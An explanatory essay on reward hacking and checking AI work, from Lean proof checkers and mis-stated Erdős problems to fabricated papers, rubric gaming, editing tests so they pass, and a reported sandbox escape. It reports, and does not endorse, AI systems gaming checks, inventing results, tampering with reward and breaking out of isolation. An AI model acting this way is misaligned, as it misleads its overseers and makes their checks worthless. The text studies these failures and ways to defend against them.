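Software that checks Lean proofs needs protection because Lean files can run code and change definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It uses a checker called Comparator, which compiles each submission in isolation and accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition behind it match a trusted copy, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel confirms all of it again from the beginning. These checks block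 submissions that prove a similar but easier theorem, redefine a term or assume the result.

With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other systems solved none. If the proof checker is sound, a system fails safely on problems it can't solve, as in the toy model.

Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolation. The evidence that these have no faults is again mostly that attacks on them have failed, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) mentions an exploit of the Lean kernel that developers have since fixed. But thousands of proofs depend on the same small kernel, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than a script written for one task.

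The kernel can also expose mistakes that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, turned it into Lean. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a key step in the draft was wrong. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

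### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't judge whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If it doesn't, a flawless proof can be an exploit.

*Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection of Lean statements that a team at Google DeepMind maintains. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. In 83% of these, the error came from translating a condition incorrectly or misunderstanding how Lean represents something.

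One definition, for example, was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of the variable, including powers higher than any in the polynomial. Lean gives those powers a coefficient of 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection. When people inspect its results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. This isn't surprising, because an open problem is usually very hard and a mistaken version can be easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are trivial by mistake, and a prover can settle 0.5% of the other 980. It settles the 20 trivial ones and about five real ones, so 80% of its successes are exploits. A better prover that settled 10% of the real problems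 would solve 98 of them, and the share of exploits would fall to 17%. The share falls as the prover improves because the number of trivial statements is fixed.

AlphaProof found one such exploit in Erdős Problem 918. The problem is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. The question is whether a network can require a very large infinity of colours while all its parts of a certain smaller size require at most a countable infinity. An internal draft used "exactly" instead of "at most", following an ambiguity in the published sources. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version, and the contributors corrected the draft.

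In Problem 728, the error was in the original question. The question asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both larger than $\varepsilon n$, such that

$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!\quad\text{and}\quad a+b>n+C\log n.$$

For $\varepsilon<1$, anyone can set $b=n$. Both sides of the division are then $a!\,n!$, and any large enough $a$ satisfies the other conditions. The corrected version adds an upper limit on $a+b-n$, which must now stay close to a multiple of $\log n$. Since $a+b-n$ is just $a$ when $b=n$, $a$ would have to be close to a multiple of $\log n$ and also larger than a fixed fraction of $n$, which is impossible once $n$ is large.

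*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January. The result is real mathematics, but people had to decide which version of the problem it solved. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an initial attempt, and in the spirit of the question as the Erdős problems community had reconstructed it. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) similarly counts the result as an answer to a strengthened version, because the original is ambiguous.

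A proof can solve the intended problem even if the formal statement is wrong. The formal version of Problem 124 contained an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

Counting solved problems is harder than counting accepted proofs. AlphaProof Nexus, a later system from DeepMind, tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom traced these to seven problems and found that four were clearly resolved. The answer to a fifth depended on the definition of "density". The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. For the other two problems, the system had settled only some parts or a variant.

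For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from the collection and produced the other 18 with AI. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, compared each of these 18 with the original question. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that best represented the problem.

People with relevant expertise review each contribution to the collection, and more than a third of the statements are simple tests or basic facts that help confirm that definitions behave as expected. An audit of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and tests, still found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended.

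Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to fit the result. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He had found it using Claude Fable 5, and a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also used the collection's existing statement, with only technical changes.

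The official Navier–Stokes prize problem gives four alternatives to prove, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The formal statement makes this restriction explicit, so the proof doesn't show whether a smooth flow can break down without such a force.

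## Why open-ended tasks favour the loophole

Machine-checked proof works well because a formal statement can capture nearly everything people want from a proof. Few other tasks can be specified so completely. As tasks become more open-ended, honest work usually takes more effort, while passing the check may take the same effort or less. There are four reasons for this, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

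### From a lemma to a research project

Suppose a hospital wants to make better use of its operating theatres. It could start by asking an AI system to prove the following lemma. If staff take operations from a list and give each one to whichever theatre is free first, the day lasts at most twice as long as under the best possible schedule. The proof is short. No theatre stands idle before the last operation to finish begins, so its start time is at most the average workload per theatre. No schedule can be shorter than that average or than any single operation, so the start time plus the length of that last operation is at most twice the best time. A proof checker can confirm this in seconds. To cheat, the system would need a fault in the checker or in the formal statement.

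Next, the hospital asks for a program that plans each day's operations. A program that does this properly has to allow for surgeons' hours, cleaning and emergencies. The hospital tests it on 200 past days and checks that no theatre runs late. If no test counts the patients, a program can pass by leaving the longest operations off the schedule. It takes weeks of use to find out whether a program that passed the one-minute tests is any good.

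Finally, the hospital asks for research into how to shorten waiting lists. An honest system has to collect data and try out a change, which may have no effect, while a dishonest one can describe a trial that never happened. A referee can read the report in an afternoon, but running the trial to check the result would take as long as doing the research honestly.

With some invented numbers of hours, the tasks might compare like this:

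| Task | Honest work | Exploit | Routine check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma | 2 | 10,000 | under a minute | the same |
| Program | 300 | 30 | a minute | 100 |
| Research | 3,000 | 20 | 2 | 3,000 |

A random search that stops at the first accepted output would then return an exploit 0.02% of the time for the lemma, 91% for the program and 99% for the research.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the research task. GPT-5 wrote papers about AI without running any experiments. It invented the results and used tricks such as claiming huge improvements, choosing flattering comparisons or hiding a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers, with a pass mark based on 200 real submissions to a machine-learning conference. Acceptance rates reached 82%, even though GPT-5 knew nothing about the reviewers and got no feedback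 from them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. When asked to detect fabrication, they did barely better than chance. The experiment tested only a low-effort check, since the reviewers could read the paper but not run any code, and it involved no human reviewers.

### More ways to pass without doing the task

One reason is that accepted outputs can multiply faster than intended solutions. Suppose $n$ yes-or-no qualities matter and the judge checks $k$ of them. Then $2^{n-k}$ combinations pass, but only one has all $n$ qualities. For the lemma, $k$ is nearly $n$. If 12 qualities matter in the program and the tests cover 10, four combinations pass. If 40 matter in the research and a referee checks 20, about a million pass, even though the referee checks twice as many qualities as the tests do.

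This is only a counting argument, and rare outputs can still be easy to find. The argument matters when the unchecked qualities take effort to achieve, because a system can then save effort by dropping them, for example by not running the experiment.

Some evidence comes from training with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to open-ended questions. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that if the rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can fail on that point and still earn full reward.

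Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions this way. Even with a fairly accurate judge, strong models picked the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but picked the answers from before training when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria could be met by mentioning something, which rewards saying more. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is entirely right 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21%. The researchers describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

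### The effort of convincing a judge

Another reason is that fooling the judge may take the same effort however hard the task is. Making up a trial with 10,000 patients takes about as long as making up one with 100, but running the larger trial takes far longer. The exploit in the toy model at the start had this kind of fixed difficulty.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how training exploits a judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share for which three stronger models all rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step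 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a loose match. This mix barely changed during training, between subjects or between judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes. When they repeated the medical experiment with models two and four times as large, they saw much the same rise. So the same few weaknesses remained exploitable. But they did not compare easy questions with hard ones, so it remains an assumption that exploiting the judge takes the same effort as tasks get harder.

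Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues proved that averaging independent reviews reduces random error, and the average of three has a third of the variance of a single review. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers share. If reviewers tend to give a fabricated paper 7 out of 10 and the pass mark is 6, extra reviewers make it more likely to pass.

Harder tasks can also be harder to exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat did so less on a harder programming benchmark than on an easier one, and suggests that cheating was more difficult there. The impossible software tasks described earlier showed a similar pattern. In debate, however, a long argument with a hidden error may be easy to write but infeasible to refute.

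### One habit for every task

A system can also learn a single way of satisfying checkers and use it on every task, while honest work requires new skills. In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished between two types of exploit. One type is intricate, such as a long series of joystick movements that happens to trigger a bug in one video game and add points. It takes a long description and is useless in other games. Millidge compares it to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples, and expects larger models and more varied training to make it less common.

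A simple exploit has a short description and works almost anywhere. One example is finding the file that contains the tests and editing it so they always pass. Training on varied tasks favours this kind of exploit. Suppose each kind of task takes 1,000 units of learning to do honestly, while a general habit of satisfying checkers takes 5,000 units to learn and another 10 to adapt to each kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, honest work takes less learning. With six kinds, honest work takes 6,000 units and the habit takes 5,060. With 100 kinds, honest work takes 100,000 units and the habit takes 6,000.

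Millidge therefore considers honest behaviour only *metastable*, like a ball resting in a shallow dip beside a deeper one. A model may stay honest for a while during training, but enough exploration will find the loophole. He writes that he wasn't very worried about reward hacking at first, because the well-known examples from video games were intricate. He also notes that, as an exception, a superintelligent system asked for a standard sorting program would probably just write it, because that is easier than fooling the tests.

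Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a broader explanation, which they call the *proxy compression hypothesis*. It attributes reward hacking to three forces:

- **Compression:** a reward reduces many human aims to something much simpler, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.
- **Amplification:** training pushes a model towards high scores, including those it can get more cheaply by exploiting the reward's blind spots.
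- **Co-adaptation:** the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, and often end up preserving the blind spots.

The hypothesis helps organise a large literature but is loose enough to fit almost any case of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues assert that exploiting blind spots takes less computation, but they don't measure the difference. Co-adaptation also doesn't always preserve blind spots, since the hacker-fixer loop closed many of them on KernelBench.

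The claim that exploits carry over between tasks has better support. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit rewards, so the results show that the habit can spread between tasks, but not how often ordinary training produces it. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which models that had learned easy forms of gaming sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to.

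Detection carried over less well. A detector trained on either sycophancy or padded answers recognised the other fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores between either of these and gaming coding tasks were only 0.55 to 0.62. A designer may therefore need a new detector for a different kind of exploit, even when the model can apply behaviour it has already learned.

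A habit that exploits a rubric can be very simple. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric each time, so that fixed templates work less reliably. But if all criteria have equal weight and the same number remain each time, the average reward for any answer stays the same. The summary then still raises the reward on average, so any benefit has to come from how training responds to the extra noise.

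### Bringing the verifier within reach

Open-ended tasks also require a wider range of actions. A system that proves lemmas only has to return text. One that writes software needs to run code, and one that does research may need internet access and the help of other AI agents. A designer could check all 100,000 sequences that are possible with 10 actions at each of five steps, but 100 actions at each of 50 steps give $10^{100}$ sequences, which is too many to check. In some of those, the system reads an answer file, rewrites a test or breaks into the computer that grades it, and these exploits need not get harder as the research does.

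Millidge discusses a 2026 incident in which, by his account, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and hacked an outside service that might have held the answers. The files they needed for their task were missing, so they couldn't have completed it honestly. This incident shows that such exploits are possible, but not how much the range of actions available to the models contributes to them. Zhang's comparison of two ways of editing files is the closest to a controlled test, but it was too small to settle the question.

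Restricting access would help, and Thaman's defences show that it doesn't have to make office tasks harder. But a researcher who can't go online, run programs or contact anyone will find many projects impossible.

Fixing each loophole as it turns up has another weakness, according to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post. Someone who fixes one flaw and then relaxes is assuming that nothing powerful is searching for similar flaws. In the post's analogy, guards who start watching prisoners in office block 17 get better work from them there, but the prisoners can dig their tunnel from block 18 instead. A reply to the post argues that it would be better to avoid creating a powerful adversary than to defend against one. Developers would then need to catch the rare failures that could produce an adversary, but no adversary would yet be trying to evade their detector.

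### Holding back part of the goal

Machine learning developers detect overfitting by testing a model on examples they kept out of its training. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, proposed doing the same with goals. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) The designer describes the goal in many overlapping ways, gives the planner only some of the descriptions as a *target goal*, and keeps the rest as a *validation goal*.

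For example, the target goal might be to have hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The validation goal might require the plan to use the kitchen kettle, make no loud noise, and leave the number of people in the house unchanged. If a plan meets the target goal but fails validation, the designer has probably specified the target badly.

Gillen points out that a designer who keeps rewriting the target until a plan passes validation is in effect training on the validation goal. If each bad plan has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 passes. Gillen also points out that a planner with information about the validation will plan around it as it would any other obstacle.

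The second part of the proposal deals with planners that know about the check. Let $g$ be the target goal, $q$ the validation goal and $h$ the statement that $g$ is correctly specified. The system's actual goal is

$$u=\begin{cases}g & \text{if } h \text{ is true}\\ \text{shut down} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To find out whether $h$ is true, the system works out what plan it would have made if it had been pursuing $g$ alone and had expected to carry the plan out immediately, then checks whether that plan meets $q$. The system has to treat $h$ like a fact about the past, which it can discover but not change. Gillen compares this to a patient who hopes for a negative medical test but doesn't tamper with it, because they need the true result to decide what to do. As a precaution, the designer makes shutting down worth more than pursuing $g$, so that if the system does rig the test, it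 will rig it in favour of shutting down.

All this depends on simulating the planner without letting it learn about the validation. Gillen thinks this is feasible because game-playing programs already predict opponents who don't know they are being simulated. He acknowledges that representing $h$ correctly inside an advanced AI could be very difficult.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection. People want AI systems to find clever solutions that nobody expected. In his view, these have the same structure as gamed specifications and differ only in whether people like the result, so a method that reliably blocks one will also block the other. In the coffee example, a system that borrows a neighbour's espresso machine fails validation for not using the kettle, even though the user might be delighted.

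Gillen replied that there is a real difference, which is whether the plan exploits a gap between the specification and what people want. If the validation goal contains only things they want, it won't block a good surprise. Byrnes then said that a condition describing how the designer expects the solution to look rules out surprises, but one that restates something the designer wants does no harm. He also liked the idea of holding back some conditions, provided a shutdown leads people to investigate what went wrong. He compared this to Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the space shuttle's software, in which a separate group tested the finished program and treated any error as very serious.

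Gillen largely agreed, and the two positions are compatible. A clever solution does differ from a gamed specification, but the difference depends on what people want, so nobody can find it by examining the plan alone. People can write down nearly everything they want from the lemma, but they may not know what they want from a research result until they see it, which leaves little to put in a validation goal.

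### Systems that don't look for their grader's mistakes

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against building systems that aim to find plans a grader rates highly, because such a system has a reason to look for plans the grader overrates. He compared a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. At first they behave alike, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices flaws in his mother's judgement and starts to exploit them. For instance, if she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may give better ratings to plans that involve spending time near the gym.

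Searching more widely makes this worse, even if the search isn't looking for mistakes. Suppose many plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve. The highest-rated of three plans is on average overrated by 0.85 standard deviations, the highest-rated of 1,000 by 3.2, and the highest-rated of a million by 4.9. Turner thinks that people mostly avoid the extreme form of this *optimiser's curse* because they consider only a few plans, and that a search over all possible plans suffers most from it.

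He adds that the problem seems no smaller for simple goals such as planting flowers, which suggests to him that the design is at fault, not the goal. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against a system as intelligent as the grader. He proposes instead to train systems that care about the flowers rather than the grader's opinion of them. He accepts using a grader to give rewards during training, as long as the trained system doesn't aim for high grades.

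Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't remove the need for a good evaluation. Any highly capable system has to select strongly among possible plans, and if it selects for slightly the wrong thing, the results will be bad. Training can also give a system the wrong values. If developers reward a system for a picture of diamonds because they mistake it for real ones, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds. Byrnes similarly thought that the conflict between the designer and the system would remain, and that Turner's argument applied mainly to simple graders that never change.

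Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because a system that cares about diamonds has no reason to fool itself about them. Shah replied that graders don't have to be perfect either, as long as the system can't exploit their errors. Shah's condition is absolute hardness, which lasts only until the system becomes capable enough to exploit them. Turner's design would remove a trained system's reason to look for exploits, but training would still reinforce whatever scores well, so an open-ended task would still need a judge that is hard to fool during training. The exchange consists of arguments and thought experiments, and no experiment has compared the two designs.

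### Appeals, confessions and audits

In 2026, Millidge proposed treating the problem as institutional design. Training would resemble a legal system, with several fallible parts that check each other.

The system in training could appeal at any time if a task was impossible or its verifier was wrong. It would have to provide evidence, such as proof that a file was missing, and state the probability $p$ that the appeal would succeed. It would then pay a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, known as the Brier score, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is $t$, the average penalty is

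$$(p-t)^2+t(1-t),$$

which is smallest when $p=t$. Claiming 90% for an appeal with a 30% chance adds 0.36 to the average penalty, so exaggerating doesn't pay. To catch systems that fail to appeal when they should, developers would sometimes force an appeal or set a task that they knew to be impossible.

After finishing a task, the system would write a confession listing any exploits it had used, and receive a separate reward for its accuracy. This reward must not affect how the system learns to do the task. Otherwise, the system might start using exploits in order to confess them. A verifier with an archive of past exploits would examine the work independently. If the two reports conflicted, a more powerful second verifier would investigate, and people would settle the hardest cases. Even when neither report listed a problem, developers would audit a few runs at random.

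The right to appeal has the most experimental support of any part of this design, since some models cheated much less on impossible software tasks when they could flag the tasks for a person. Millidge calls the whole design speculative. The second verifier can also make mistakes, and the verifiers might share a blind spot with the system they are checking.

He also argues that a system in training can keep trying exploits and learning from each reward, whereas only people can give the verifier new information about what they want. He therefore expects methods that train a verifier against the system to work for a while and then probably fail as optimisation gets stronger. He aims only to make exploiting a task much harder than doing it properly.

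Appeals and confessions also become more difficult to use as tasks become more open-ended, because they work best when someone can check them. A second verifier can easily confirm that a file was missing or that a program left patients off the schedule, but it is much harder to settle whether a research question was worth asking or a result is important. Millidge suggests marking ambiguous cases as unresolved and sometimes not training on them, which would leave the most open-ended work with the least training.
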